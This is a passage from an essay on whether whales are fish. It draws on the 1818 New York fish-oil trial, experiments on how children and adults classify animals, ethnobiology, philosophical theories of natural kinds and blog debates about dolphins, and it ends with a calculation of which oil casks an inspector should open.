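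This also removes most of Sainsbury's paradox. The paradox arises if we accept that people in 1818 spoke truly when they said "whales are fish" and then repeat their words as our own. We can only do that if the words still mean the same thing. Someone who thinks that "fish" has kept a single meaning has to reject one half of the paradox, most naturally by saying that the speakers of 1818 were wrong. That position is consistent, but the single meaning it requires is very hard to identify, given the evidence from clams, sharks and Goldsmith.

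### What naturalists discovered and what they decided

One way to separate discoveries from decisions is to state what people learned without using the disputed word. "Whales have lungs" and "the ancestors of whales walked on land" do not contain "fish", and both would be true even if English speakers still called whales fish.

Apart from facts of this kind, the claim that "whales are mammals, not fish" contains little more than a choice about how widely to apply "fish". Zoologists introduced "mammal", by contrast, for a group they had defined by milk and similar features, so they could then discover that whales belong to it.

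Astronomers made the same kind of choice more openly in 2006, when they voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. They had a reason to narrow the term, because they had discovered other bodies like Pluto beyond Neptune, one of them about as large. But no observation could have shown that Pluto was not a planet, and astronomers who voted against the definition were not misinformed about Pluto's size or orbit.

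Such a decision can still be good or bad. LaPorte thinks that scientists make real progress even though they change the meanings of their words, so a new theory can be better than the old one despite a change of meaning. We can compare Artedi with Linnaeus by asking whose groups let naturalists infer more about animals they had not yet dissected, without asking who was faithful to the true meaning of "fish".

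No one formally decided to change the meaning of "fish", so the change has no exact date. Zoologists had mostly adopted the narrow sense, which excludes whales, by the time of the trial. Other people learned it later from schoolbooks, cheap encyclopedias, or being corrected as children. Dupré remarks that children still have to be taught that whales are not fish. This may be only because whales look like fish, but children would also need to be taught this if excluding whales were just a convention about how to use the word.

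## Experiments and field studies on how people classify animals

Each of the four verdicts on "a whale is a fish" predicts how speakers will react when they learn what is inside the animal. We can't test the New Yorkers of 1818, but psychologists have tested children and adults on similar cases, and anthropologists have asked people who hunt and fish how they sort animals.

### What children infer from the name "fish"

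Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four-year-olds rely on an animal's name or its looks when they guess something new about it. In one question, the experimenter showed a child pictures of a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark. She called the tropical fish and the shark "fish" and the dolphin a "dolphin", although the shark looked more like the dolphin. She said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water, and asked how the shark breathes.

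Nineteen children answered 20 questions of this kind, some about animals and others about substances such as gold. They followed the name 68 percent of the time. Seven did so consistently, and none consistently followed appearances. Another 20 children heard the same questions without the facts about the first two pictures and got 53 percent right, about what they would have got by guessing. The first group was therefore reasoning from what the experimenter said rather than from what they already knew. Twenty Stanford undergraduates answered harder versions and followed the name 86 percent of the time.

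These averages cover all the questions, so we don't know how many children answered correctly about the shark.

A third group of children saw the same pictures, but the experimenter called the shark a "dolphin". The name and the appearance now suggested the same answer, and the children gave it 88 percent of the time. For the shark, that answer was that it comes up for air, which is false, so the children trusted the experimenter's names even when she used them wrongly.

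This suggests how the broad sense of "fish" could mislead people. A child who hears that a whale is a fish may conclude that it breathes underwater, even if the speaker meant only that it lives in the sea. Gelman and Markman did not test a dolphin labeled a "fish", but their results suggest that this mistake is quite likely.

Children do not always use an animal's name to infer facts about it, however. In a later study, the experimenter told 20 children that the tropical fish weighed 20 pounds and the dolphin 100 pounds, then asked about the shark. Because weight depends on size, appearance was a better guide than the name. On questions like this, the children followed the name only 49 percent of the time. Four nearly always went by the name, four nearly always went by appearance, and the other twelve showed no clear pattern. Some four-year-olds had apparently begun to learn which kinds of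 facts members of a category share.

The researchers also checked that the children were not just matching sounds. When two pictures had different names for the same kind of thing, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", children still chose by category 63 percent of the time. When they only had to pick a coloured dot to put on a picture, a task in which the category should not matter, they did so 57 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. But the gap between 63 and 57 percent is small, so some of the preference for names may be a habit rather than a theory about animals.

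In all these studies an adult supplied the names. Gelman and Markman expected children to rely more on appearances when they have to decide for themselves what to call something. The New York jurors had this harder task, since the lawyers were arguing about the name.

### Raccoons that look like skunks

The psychologist Frank Keil studied how children decide what to call an animal. In one of his stories, an animal looked exactly like a skunk but had a raccoon's heart and bones, and raccoon parents and babies. As Gelman and Markman summarise the results, the youngest children called it a skunk. Children did not treat an animal's insides as an important reason for calling it one thing or another until about second grade, when American children are seven or eight.

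In other stories someone altered the animal on purpose. JoVE's *categories and inductive inferences* describes a raccoon that was turned black with a white stripe and implanted with glands that made it smell like a skunk. Kindergarten children tended to think it had become a skunk, while fourth-graders said it was still a raccoon. Children of every age agreed that altering a manufactured object changes what it is, so a tire made into a shoe is a shoe.

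In her master's thesis, *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects* (1998), Asplin repeated the surgery stories with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. She scored each answer 1 if the person thought the animal had become the other kind, 2 if they were unsure, and 3 if they thought it was still the original kind. For familiar animals such as raccoons, the seven-year-olds averaged 1.02, the ten-year-olds 1.35 and the adults 1.78.

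The age groups rank in the same order as in Keil's study, but the adults' score is surprisingly low. Their average was below 2, so they said the animal had changed more often than they said it had not. When Asplin asked what kind of babies the animal would have, the adults averaged 2.27, so some must have thought that a raccoon could become a skunk and still give birth to raccoons. Fifteen adults are too few to show how common this view is, but it is hard to explain if people always name an animal by its hidden nature.

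The reasons people gave also changed with age. One of the seven-year-olds' 210 reasons was a biological explanation, compared with 46 of the adults' 220. One person said of a guitarfish, a kind of ray, "It's still a guitarfish, it just looks like a shark."

Psychologists call this way of thinking *essentialism*, the belief that the members of a kind share a hidden nature that makes them what they are. In *Child categorization*, a review of the research, Gelman and Meyer (2010) argue that from a young age, children's categories depend on how similar things look as well as on simple theories about what things are.

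In Keil's stories, people decide which of two species an animal belongs to. Nobody at the trial disputed the sperm whale's species, but they disagreed about which larger group it belonged to. People may use different rules for that decision, so someone who calls Keil's disguised animal a raccoon might not side with Mitchill about the whale.

### Two criteria for one word

In Putnam's best-known thought experiment about words for kinds, a distant planet called Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but has a different chemical composition. According to *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), philosophers have usually said that this liquid is not water. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked whether other people agree.

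The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension questions. Each person read one story about a liquid, a metal or an animal. In the look-alike stories, the sample had every visible property of water, gold or a tiger but a different underlying nature. In the other stories, it had neither the visible properties nor the underlying nature. The researchers took the look-alike stories word for word from a philosopher who had written them for another purpose, so they could not have slanted the wording towards the result they expected.

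People then chose one of three statements: the sample is a member of the kind, it is not, or there is a sense in which it is and a sense in which it ultimately is not. The table gives the percentage who chose each.

| Sample | Is a member | Is not a member | Is in one sense, is not in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like gold, different nature | 6 | 26 | 68 |
| Looks like water, different nature | 21 | 25 | 54 |
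| Looks like a tiger, different nature | 21 | 37 | 42 |
| Different from a tiger in looks and nature | 0 | 75 | 25 |

Only a minority gave the philosophers' answer in any of the look-alike stories. The result is weakest for the tiger, though, which is the only one of the three comparable to the whale. The two most common answers about tigers were five percentage points apart, and only 144 people answered, split between the two versions of the story, so a few different answers would have reversed the order.

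The last row also gives a reason for caution. A quarter of the people who read about an animal with neither the looks nor the nature of a tiger still said that it was a tiger in a sense. Some of them may have picked the longest statement because it sounded the most thoughtful, and people who read about the look-alikes may have done the same.

To address this worry, Tobia and colleagues asked another 182 people to rate the two halves of the long statement separately, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as the midpoint. For the look-alikes, agreement averaged 4.73 that there is a sense in which the sample belongs to the kind and 4.39 that there is a sense in which it does not, both only a little above the midpoint.

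They conclude that people probably have two separate tests for whether something belongs to a kind, one for how it looks and behaves and another for its underlying nature. They also discuss a rival explanation, that people may have a single test for water that adds up looks and chemistry, and the Twin Earth liquid may score somewhere in the middle. Similarly, a man of five foot eleven is in a sense tall and in a sense not because he is near the boundary, even though "tall" has only one meaning.

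Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, give this explanation some support. In three experiments they also found that ordinary speakers care about both appearance and underlying nature. But participants' judgments came in degrees, as we would expect from a single scale. The more a new sample resembled the familiar ones, the more readily people applied the word to it.

If "fish" is a matter of degree, like "tall", people who know a whale's anatomy should say it is "sort of" a fish. Mitchill and Goldsmith instead gave firm and opposite answers, which better fits the view that "fish" has two senses, but the answers of two learned men don't show how New Yorkers in general used the word.

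Some people may also count the liquid as water while others do not, rather than each person seeing it both ways. Tobia and colleagues mention an earlier study by Corcoran, who asked people whether they agreed that the liquid was water. The average fell near the middle of the scale, but the answers clustered towards the two ends. The fourteen practical witnesses' answers about fish oil in New York would have shown the same pattern if averaged.

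Still, in a study by Machery and Seppälä, also described by Tobia and colleagues, some people agreed both that "in a sense, tomatoes are vegetables" and that in a sense they are not really vegetables. Both statements are consistent with Justice Gray's view.

### The salmon in the laboratory and at the market

If people have two tests, the situation might affect which one they use. Tobia and colleagues gave 456 people a story about a look-alike of water, gold or tigers, and then a rule to apply. In one version, a university had to provide students with water, gold or tigers for a science examination. In another, a town required residents to get approval before using them for certain purposes, such as using water to make a pool at home. People were more willing to count the look-alike as the real thing under the town's rule than under the university's.

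The researchers repeated the test with a more realistic case. In the story, a laboratory had modified the genes of salmon so that the fish grew all year instead of only in summer, without changing their looks or taste. Some participants read that the fish were for use in a laboratory and others that they were on sale at a farmers' market, and all rated how much they agreed that the modified fish were salmon. Both the 150 people who answered online and the 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, agreed more if they had read the market story.

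This is the most dependable result in the paper because it appeared in two very different groups. Inattention is unlikely to explain it, since all the graduate students passed the comprehension question. But the setting explained only about 5 percent of the variation in the online answers and 6.5 percent in the students' answers, so most of the differences between people had other causes.

The story also made the decision easier than most real ones. It stated that the genetic difference was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", and a reader who believed this had little reason to deny that the fish at the market was salmon. The lawyers in *Maurice v. Judd* disputed, among other things, whether the difference between whale oil and liver oil mattered to an inspector.

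People may treat real statutes differently from a simple town rule about swimming pools. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), Tobia and two legal scholars, Brian Slocum and Victoria Nourse, surveyed lay readers on whether a term in a law has its everyday meaning or a technical one. Readers often chose a technical legal meaning, and they considered the kind of text in which the word appeared.

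This counts against Anthon's assumption that ordinary readers expect a statute to follow common usage. But it doesn't help Judd much, because readers who expect a special legal meaning don't necessarily expect a zoologist's. They might expect the lawmakers to have supplied their own definition, as California later did. The respondents were also modern readers, who live with far more regulation than New Yorkers did in 1818.

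English speakers can use phrases that linguists call *hedges* to indicate which standard they have in mind, and linguists often illustrate them with whales. Many people who would reject "a whale is a fish" will accept "loosely speaking, a whale is a fish". "Technically" sounds natural before "a whale is a mammal" but wrong before "a whale is a fish".

The linguist Paul Kay argued in *Linguistic Competence and Folk Theories of Language* (1983) that "loosely speaking" and "technically" depend on different everyday ideas about how words work. "Loosely speaking" suggests that a word has a proper meaning of its own, which the speaker is stretching. "Technically" suggests that a group of experts has the right to decide how people should use the word. English speakers apparently find both ideas natural, though philosophers treat them as rival theories.

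Kay's account also explains why the odd sentence can become acceptable. Speakers use "technically" to refer to an authority, but listeners have to work out which one. A New York dealer who had just read about the verdict could have complained that, technically, a whale is a fish, and his friends would have understood that he meant the law rather than zoology. A Californian can likewise say that, technically, a bee is a fish.

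One weakness of evidence from hedges such as "loosely speaking" is that linguists often rely on their own sense of which sentences sound right. The whale is a good example for a modern linguist because people now learn at school that it is not a fish. In 1818, an ordinary speaker might have called a whale a fish without thinking the term loose.

One study asked fairly directly how far people let experts decide how animals are classified. Hampton (1998), in *Folk biology and external definitions*, describes work by Kalish, who asked people to imagine a dispute about whether some animal belonged to a class such as "elephant", and to say whether the facts could always settle it or whether it might come down to opinion. In more than a quarter of the judgments about animals, people said that the facts could not settle it. Most judgments went the other way, which gives some support to Kripke and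 Putnam. But a theory on which everyone defers to experts about the hidden nature of animals would predict a much smaller minority.

### Species, fish and cassowaries

Mitchill's whale raises a question about a larger group of animals than Keil's raccoons do, and field research suggests that this difference matters. In *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, Atran (1998) draws on decades of studies of how people in small-scale societies name plants and animals. He uses ranks developed by the anthropologist Brent Berlin. The broadest are "plant" and "animal", followed by *life forms* such as bird, fish, tree and bug, and then by groups such as robin, shark and oak, which Atran calls *generic species*.

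He claims that everyday and scientific categories agree best at the level of generic species. For large animals and flowering plants, a generic species is often the same group as a zoologist's or botanist's species or genus, and a visiting biologist usually finds it as obvious as the local people do. But people who seldom need to tell bats apart may have one name for the whole order.

Agreement is worse for life forms, which are groups of biologically diverse animals that share a few visible features, such as a skin covering, and a way of living in air, in water or on land. "Fish" is one of Atran's examples.

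Atran's account fits the trial fairly well. The witnesses could talk about sperm whales and right whales without confusion, and zoologists recognise both. They disagreed when they had to say which larger group whales belonged to. On his account, this is the level at which we should expect a naturalist and a fisherman to disagree, even if neither is ignorant.

Atran separates this general-purpose system from the special-purpose ones that also exist in every culture, such as edible and inedible, or wild and domestic. He denies that people anywhere classify living things only by their uses. The general system lets people make guesses about things they have not seen. If one robin has a disease, for example, they can guess that other birds are more likely to have it than other animals are. "Fish oil" in a dealer's warehouse looks more like a special-purpose category, and if so, nobody should expect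 it to follow either the zoologist's groups or the ordinary speaker's life forms.

Atran tested the general system by comparing students in the American Midwest with the Itzaj Maya of the Central American lowlands. He found that both groups preferred the level of generic species when inferring that living things share a trait. He finds this striking because the Americans knew rather little about individual species, and he infers that the preference may be a general feature of the human mind.

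Hampton points out that the comparison is difficult because the two groups answered different questions. The Maya were asked whether plants and animals would catch a disease of some essential part, while the Americans were asked about diseases, proteins and enzymes identified only by a letter. The researchers had to change the questions to make them meaningful to both groups, but the changes may have made the answers more alike. Hampton also thinks Atran pays too little attention to the remaining differences. The claim about naming does not depend on this experiment, since it comes from many separate field studies.

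Not every animal fits into a life form. The cassowary is a large, flightless bird of New Guinea with feathers that look like coarse hair. The Kalam, a people of the New Guinea highlands, use the word *yakt* for flying birds and bats, but they put the cassowary in a category of its own. The anthropologist Ralph Bulmer, who lived among them, asked why in *Why Is the Cassowary Not a Bird?* (1967).

The cassowary's body partly explains why the Kalam put it in a separate category. It cannot fly, has tiny wings, and walks about the forest on heavy legs. But Bulmer argued that the category also reflected the cassowary's place in Kalam life. Hunters spoke of it as a kind of relative and had to follow special rules when they killed one. Atran similarly notes that plants and animals that fall outside any life form are often the ones that matter most to a community, such as maize for the Maya.

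The Kalam knew the cassowary's body well when they set it apart from birds. They hunted and butchered the animal, so they had seen more of its insides than most people who call it a bird. Like Belon with his porpoises, they classified it by something other than its body.

In his review of *Trying Leviathan*, Anderson recalls finding that the fishing people of Hong Kong regarded whales and porpoises as anomalous, fish on the outside but like mammals inside and in their behaviour. They treated these animals as sacred, as they did other strange fish. Nobody hunted them, and anyone who killed one by accident had to offer it to the goddess who protected the fishers.

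These fishers had noticed the same conflict between outward form and internal anatomy that divided the court, and they had not learned of it from Linnaeus. They still classed whales as fish, but of a peculiar kind. People may therefore give special treatment to an animal that fits two groups badly instead of reclassifying it, and a community can keep this arrangement if no penalty ever depends on the classification.

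Anderson also claims that all languages have a category like "fish" and that it includes whales almost everywhere. If he is right, the New Yorkers who called a whale a fish were classifying it as most people do, and the New England whalemen who kept the two apart were unusual. His opinion carries weight because he is one of the few people to have written a book on how a community classifies fish. But he makes the claim in passing and gives no count of languages, and the category in another language may not match the English word "fish". A term that covers turtles and crabs as well as whales might be closer to "sea creature".

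### From how people classify to how they should

A survey of ordinary speakers can help a court that has already decided to follow ordinary meaning. It would be less useful to a legislature still deciding whether to require inspection of whale oil, because knowing that most people call a whale a fish would help it word the law clearly but not choose which oils to inspect.

Strong, early habits of classification can also mislead people. According to *childhood essentialism* (2025), the habit of looking for a hidden nature in things is behind some of the impulse to do science, since it makes children look past misleading appearances. The same habit encourages people to think that being a woman or being Black determines what a person can do, and it goes along with stereotyping and prejudice. The fact that a way of classifying is widespread therefore doesn't show that it is right.

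Atran notes that people in many cultures believe each species has an inner essence, but that evolutionary biologists reject this idea because a species with a fixed essence could not have evolved from a different one. The belief may still be useful to a hunter, because in a hunter's experience a tiger's young are always tigers.

Experiments can inform advice if they test how well a category works, not only how many people use it. Gelman and Markman's method could show how often the name "fish" leads a child to a false belief about whales. Even then, someone would have to decide how much that mistake matters to the people who use the word. A customer who is allergic to salmon needs to know whether the modified fish will make her ill, and she cannot learn that from the number of graduate students who call it salmon.

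## Whether a practical category should give way to a scientific one

To stop the sale of watered oil, a legislature has to decide which casks an inspector should open. It could group the oils as dealers, the public or zoologists do. Philosophers disagree about when a practical grouping should give way to a scientific one, and the New York oil law is a useful test of their views because it had a narrow purpose and a fixed fee.

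### Dupré's many groupings

John Dupré thinks practical groupings seldom need to give way to scientific ones. In *Scientific Classification*, he argues that classifications are good or bad for particular purposes, so people with different purposes will rightly sort the same things differently. Magnus (2012), in *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, illustrates this with broccoli and Brussels sprouts. Botanists put them in one species, but a cook who treated them as interchangeable would spoil a recipe.

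Dupré calls his view *promiscuous realism*. It is realist because the cook's grouping depends on facts about the plants. Whether a bulb will flavour a stew is as objective as its ancestry. The view is promiscuous because it accepts many groupings.

In *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré applies the same reasoning to the marsupial mice of Australia. People sometimes say these animals aren't really mice, because they're only distantly related to the mice of other continents. He thinks this confuses scientific vocabulary with everyday vocabulary. "Marsupial" came into English from science, but "mouse" is an old everyday word that never depended on ancestry.

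He also suggests that we could have taught children that whales are "mammalian fish". The children would learn to expect milk and warm blood, and might also learn that "fish" is a loose word. But the experiments on what four-year-olds infer from names suggest that a child who hears "fish" may well expect the animal to breathe underwater, and "mammalian" would have to cancel that expectation.

Dupré is not very worried about science displacing everyday categories in practice. He thinks the names we give animals matter little to city dwellers, and that people who work with nature will refuse any change that harms their work. But a dealer can't refuse a definition that a court enforces with a $25 penalty.

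His pluralism does reject one assumption in the trial, that Samuel Mitchill's classification had authority over the statute simply because it was scientific. It helps less in choosing between Gideon Lee's meaning of "fish oil" and Captain Fish's, because that choice requires a way to compare two practical groupings.

### Taylor's two tests

Henry Taylor asks us to imagine a school photographer who groups the children by height and a school cook who groups them by what they can eat. The two groupings cut across each other, and neither is the correct way to sort children.

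Biologists sometimes sort bears in two ways for similar reasons. Bears on certain Alaskan islands descend from female polar bears and male brown bears, and can breed with both. A biologist who wants to know how the island bears came to have both polar bear DNA and brown fur has to treat all three populations as one group that exchanges genes. A biologist who studies how bears adapt to their surroundings will group the island bears only with brown bears, because the two live in the same way.

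Taylor rejects a grouping if it fails to serve its own purpose, or if a rival serves that purpose better. Astrologers count the Sun and Moon as planets to predict people's lives, but their system predicts nothing, so it fails the first test. Doctors have traditionally classified cancers by the organ where they start. If grouping them by molecular profile turns out to be a better guide to treatment, Taylor thinks doctors should prefer it for that purpose, even though the old grouping was useful.

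He then argues that "fish" fails these tests in biology. Biologists already have a rival system of clades, and a complete branch of the evolutionary tree is more useful for tracing how a trait spread and changed than one that leaves out the land vertebrates. Fish also don't share a way of life that would make them a useful group for studying adaptation.

This is why Taylor denies that science has shown that whales are not fish. "Beautiful painting" is not a scientific category either, but nobody would conclude that science has shown that *The Last Supper* is not beautiful.

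In everyday life, he thinks, people stopped calling whales fish because they wanted to agree with a scientific discovery. Since there was no such discovery, the modern category does not serve its purpose. He thinks the older category, which included whales, was too broad to help even whalemen. They cared about how an animal swims, how it flees and where it lives, but they hunted whales and had no professional interest in herring, which the category also covered. He concludes that we should reject "fish" for everyday purposes as well as scientific ones.

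This last conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. Taylor grants that the modern category of fish serves "a broad range of interests", but tests only the interest that led people to remove whales from it. People can change a category for a bad reason and then find the result useful. A diner who orders the fish and a vegetarian who makes an exception for fish both rely on a category that excludes whales, and they do so for practical purposes.

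Taylor's conclusion also conflicts with his own view of legitimacy. If a grouping is legitimate relative to a purpose, its failure at one purpose can't show that it fails at another. Taylor says he has no space to examine other uses, and at first he limits his claims to the purposes he has tested, but he drops that limit in his final verdict on "fish".

Even his point about whalemen applies to only some of the people in the business. A shipowner who sent one crew after cod and another after whales would have needed boats, sailors and storage for both. A category that covered both catches could have been useful to the shipowner, though not to the harpooner.

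Taylor does not test "fish" against the purpose of an inspection law, though his tests are well suited to it. We can ask whether a grouping helps an inspector find watered casks, and whether a different grouping would help him find more.

### Categories that support inferences

Khalidi (2013), in *Naturalizing Kinds*, gives science a larger role than Dupré or Taylor does. He thinks natural kinds are the categories that science discovers. A good scientific category is *projectible*, meaning that what we learn about some members reliably applies to others we haven't examined.

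He expects an everyday category to give way when the people who use it want the same thing as scientists do. Families and doctors both wanted to know what caused consumption, so they revised their beliefs about the disease when researchers found the tuberculosis bacterium. The category "common cold" has survived, although many unrelated viruses cause colds, because it is still useful for advising people to take care in winter.

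Khalidi uses the same principle to explain why people stopped calling whales fish. Dupré sees no good reason for the change, but Khalidi thinks ordinary speakers had probably come to share the biologists' interest in descent and in the features that go with it. That may be true of some speakers, but it is hard to believe of most, since few people know how lungfish are related to salmon.

Khalidi's main objection to the loose sense of "fish" is that we learn almost nothing from it. If the word covers whales, jellyfish, crabs and anything else people harvest from the water, then from an animal's being a fish we can infer only that it lives in water and that someone might catch it, and both facts are already part of the definition.

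The narrower category supports generalisations much better. Most of the animals that biologists call fish have gills, fins and scales, and most are cold-blooded and lay eggs. Each of these generalisations has exceptions, but Khalidi thinks the generalisations are reliable enough to make "fish" a natural kind, even though fish are not a complete branch of the evolutionary tree.

Taylor and Khalidi therefore disagree about whether "fish" is a good scientific category, although both judge categories by their usefulness. Khalidi has the better case when the purpose is prediction. The smallest branch that contains every fish also contains cows, so knowing that an animal belongs to it gives us little reason to expect gills, whereas knowing that it is a fish in the narrow sense gives us a very good one. Taylor's complete branches are better for tracing descent, which is only one of the things biologists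 do.

Khalidi would not necessarily have sided with Judd. He gives priority to knowledge-seeking purposes when deciding which categories are natural kinds, but he sees no reason for people with other purposes to defer to scientists. He quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1843 that whales "are or are not fish, according to the purpose".

His emphasis on inference still applies to the oil law. The legislature had to choose which casks to inspect before anybody had opened them, so it needed a category that helped predict which ones contained water. An inspector needs only one reliable prediction about a cask, whereas a zoologist wants a category that supports many predictions about an animal.

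Critics usually object that judging categories by purpose permits any category. If cooks can have their own, they argue, so can creationists, and nobody could say that a biologist's classification is better. Magnus answers with two conditions for natural kinds. A category must help people predict or explain things in the field they are studying, and a different category must not work equally well. A creationist's divinely ordained species fail because they don't help biologists explain living things. Magnus suspects that the field of "stuff in pockets" has no natural kinds, since no way of sorting keys and lint would meet both conditions.

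He thinks baking may well have some. The television cook Alton Brown classifies baked goods by mixing method rather than by size and shape. In his muffin method, baking soda reacts with acid to make bubbles. In his biscuit method, small pieces of solid fat melt in the oven and leave bubbles behind. By this system a cheesecake is a custard pie, and Brown reports that his cheesecakes improved once he baked them like one.

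This is a good answer to the charge that practical categories are arbitrary, because Brown could have been wrong. If treating cheesecake as custard had ruined it, he would have had a reason to change his system. The example also resembles the oil law, since it suggests that how a product is made can matter more than what people call it.

But a grouping can also serve a bad purpose well. James Maurice earned 20 cents for each cask he inspected. If the purpose were to maximise his income, the best category would be "any oil", and it would pass both of Taylor's tests. The tests cannot rule this out because Taylor deliberately avoids ranking people's interests. Applying them to a statute therefore requires a separate argument that protecting buyers counts and the inspector's income does not. That argument is easy to make here, but it comes from politics and law rather than from a theory of classification.

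### The argument about dolphins

Bloggers have also argued over whether to classify whales by ancestry or habitat. In his 2014 essay *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined trying to convince King Solomon that a whale is not a *dag* (Hebrew for "fish"). Solomon uses the word for animals that swim in the sea, and a separate word, *behemah*, for four-legged animals on land. Alexander thought the king's definition was "no better or worse" than one based on the evolutionary tree.

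The strongest form of Alexander's argument is that Solomon has made no mistake. He knows where whales live and what they look like, and learning about their ancestors would not show that he had misused his own word. His grouping could also be useful to a government, because it would put whales under the official who manages sea animals and has boats, rather than the one who manages land animals and has pasture.

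In June 2021, Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on Twitter that dolphins are fish whether or not ancestry defines the category. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (Davis, 2021) quotes the thread. If ancestry decides what counts as a fish, Soares reasoned, then every mammal is a fish, including us. If it does not, he thought we should go by the features that people notice and care about, and a dolphin is plainly a swimming sea creature.

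Soares was partly joking, and in the comments on *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* he accepted many of the objections. He still found the usual category of fish awkward. He thought someone watching an ocean documentary gains little from a word that groups lungfish with lampreys but leaves out sea turtles. He also warned that people who offer to refine our concepts are sometimes trying to steal them.

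His argument is a good one against anybody who excludes dolphins purely because of their ancestry, since the same reasoning would exclude sharks.

The programmer Zack M. Davis (2021), in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, gives a different reason for excluding dolphins from the fish: ancestry predicts many other things about an animal. An animal's genes influence nearly every part of its body, so close relatives tend to be alike even in ways that nobody has yet examined. Living in the sea produces similarities too, but far fewer of them. If we learn something new about the inside of a dolphin, it is more likely to be true of a cow than of a trout.

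Davis illustrates this with three lists of ten numbers. Davis doesn't name the lists, but we can read them as descriptions of a dolphin, a trout and a cow.

| | Features 1 to 3 | Features 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Trout | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Cow | 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The dolphin matches the trout on three features and the cow on seven. Both similarities are real, and a language might need a word for each. But if we don't know which feature we will have to guess next, we will guess right more often by grouping the dolphin with the cow.

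Davis also explains why a category can support so many guesses at once. If we see a flipper on an unknown animal, also seeing a blowhole makes us more confident that it is a dolphin. But once we know that it is a dolphin, we learn nothing more about its flippers from seeing the blowhole, because the dolphin's genes already account for both. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. Davis says it is why sorting things into categories is a useful technique in AI.

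This answers Soares's dilemma fairly well. Davis treats descent as a guide to overall similarity, not as a rule that a category must always follow. The land vertebrates changed so much when they left the water that it makes sense to leave them out of "fish". Whales can be left out for the same reason, since they descend from land vertebrates and kept most of the traits those animals had acquired.

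Alexander asked Davis to suppose that whales now resemble land mammals in 85 percent of ways and fish in 15 percent, and that after another billion years in the sea they will resemble fish in 99 percent. He asked whether Davis would still classify them by ancestry then. Davis said no, because the aim was always to have categories that give useful information. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, pointed out that on Alexander's figures, treating whales as mammals today would lead to 85 correct guesses about them for every 15 from treating them as fish.

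Achmiz's ratio is a good reason to group whales with mammals if we expect to be asked about randomly chosen features. But only one thing mattered for the oil law, whether a cask was likely to contain water. That might fall in the 85 percent or the 15 percent, or have nothing to do with the animal. Overall similarity becomes less informative as we know more precisely what we want to predict.

Davis accepts this in principle, and tells Alexander to use whichever category is better for predictions and decisions in the situation at hand. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which category to use by default. Davis's default is sensible for an encyclopedia, whose readers will have all sorts of questions. A statute is different because its writers can say in advance what they want to find out.

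The exchange about dolphins was unusually heated. Alexander's essay had used the whale as an analogy in an argument for respecting how transgender people identify, and Davis disputed that argument too. Soares said his thread was not about gender.

### Which casks to open

We can test these ideas on the oil law with a small calculation. Suppose one cask in five contains four gallons of water. The average cask then contains 0.8 gallons of water, which the buyer pays for as if it were oil. Inspection costs 20 cents a cask, so it saves buyers more than it costs if oil sells for more than 25 cents a gallon (20 cents divided by 0.8).

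The fee comes from the statute, but the rate of watering is invented, and small changes to it change the answer a lot. In this table, the four gallons stay fixed and the number of casks with water in them changes.

| Casks with water | Average water per cask | Price above which inspection pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 gallons | 10 cents a gallon |
| 1 in 5 | 0.8 gallons | 25 cents a gallon |
| 1 in 10 | 0.4 gallons | 50 cents a gallon |
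| 1 in 50 | 0.08 gallons | $2.50 a gallon |

The calculation assumes that the inspector finds all the water. If he missed it in one in five bad casks, the threshold in the second row would rise from 25 cents to a little over 31 cents.

It also counts only the buyer's money. When an inspector finds four gallons of water, the buyer keeps money that would otherwise have gone to the seller, but no one gains any oil. The wider benefit is that sellers stop bringing watered oil to market because they expect to be caught. If an inspection law worked perfectly, inspectors would find no water, and someone who looked only at their findings might wrongly conclude that the 20 cents was wasted.

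To judge whether the law was worthwhile, we need a price and a rate of watering for the same kind of oil, but the evidence at the trial mixes the kinds. The complaints behind the act seem to have been mainly about liver oil. Arthur Shapiro, reviewing *Trying Leviathan*, says that the legislature ordered inspection because of its alleged adulteration. Lee's testimony about price, however, concerned sperm oil. Accounts also differ on what Judd's casks contained. Burnett told Najafi that they held spermaceti, a waxy substance from the whale's head, rather than the oil.

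Combining the tanners' complaints about liver oil with the price of sperm oil would make inspection look better than it was for either oil. Sperm oil very probably sold for well over 25 cents a gallon, but nobody had shown that one cask in five contained water. Liver oil was more likely to contain water but was worth less per gallon.

The table compares which casks an inspector would open if the law went by zoological group, by marine origin or by how people made the oil. The table includes seal oil because sealers in Newfoundland often left the fat to drain in open vats over the summer, much as fishermen did with cod livers.

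| Oil | From a fish, in the zoologists' sense | From any sea animal | Drained slowly, not boiled dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod-liver oil | Inspect | Inspect | Inspect |
| Seal oil from open vats | Leave | Inspect | Inspect |
| Whale oil boiled at sea | Leave | Inspect | Leave |
| Sperm oil boiled at sea | Leave | Inspect | Leave |

If the problem was water left over from manufacture, the last column is the best guide. Zoological classification gives the same answers for three of the four oils, but only because whalemen happened to boil their oil and cod fishermen did not. It gives the wrong answer for seal oil, because seals are mammals. If whalemen had started draining blubber in the sun, their oil would have become as wet as liver oil, even though whales would still have been mammals.

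If the trouble was fraud, none of the three columns is much use, because a dealer can water down any oil. The relevant property would be that the buyer can't see to the bottom of the cask, which is as true of linseed oil as of whale oil. Whether the law used Lee's meaning of "fish oil" or Mitchill's meaning of "fish", the inspector would have been checking casks chosen for reasons unrelated to fraud.

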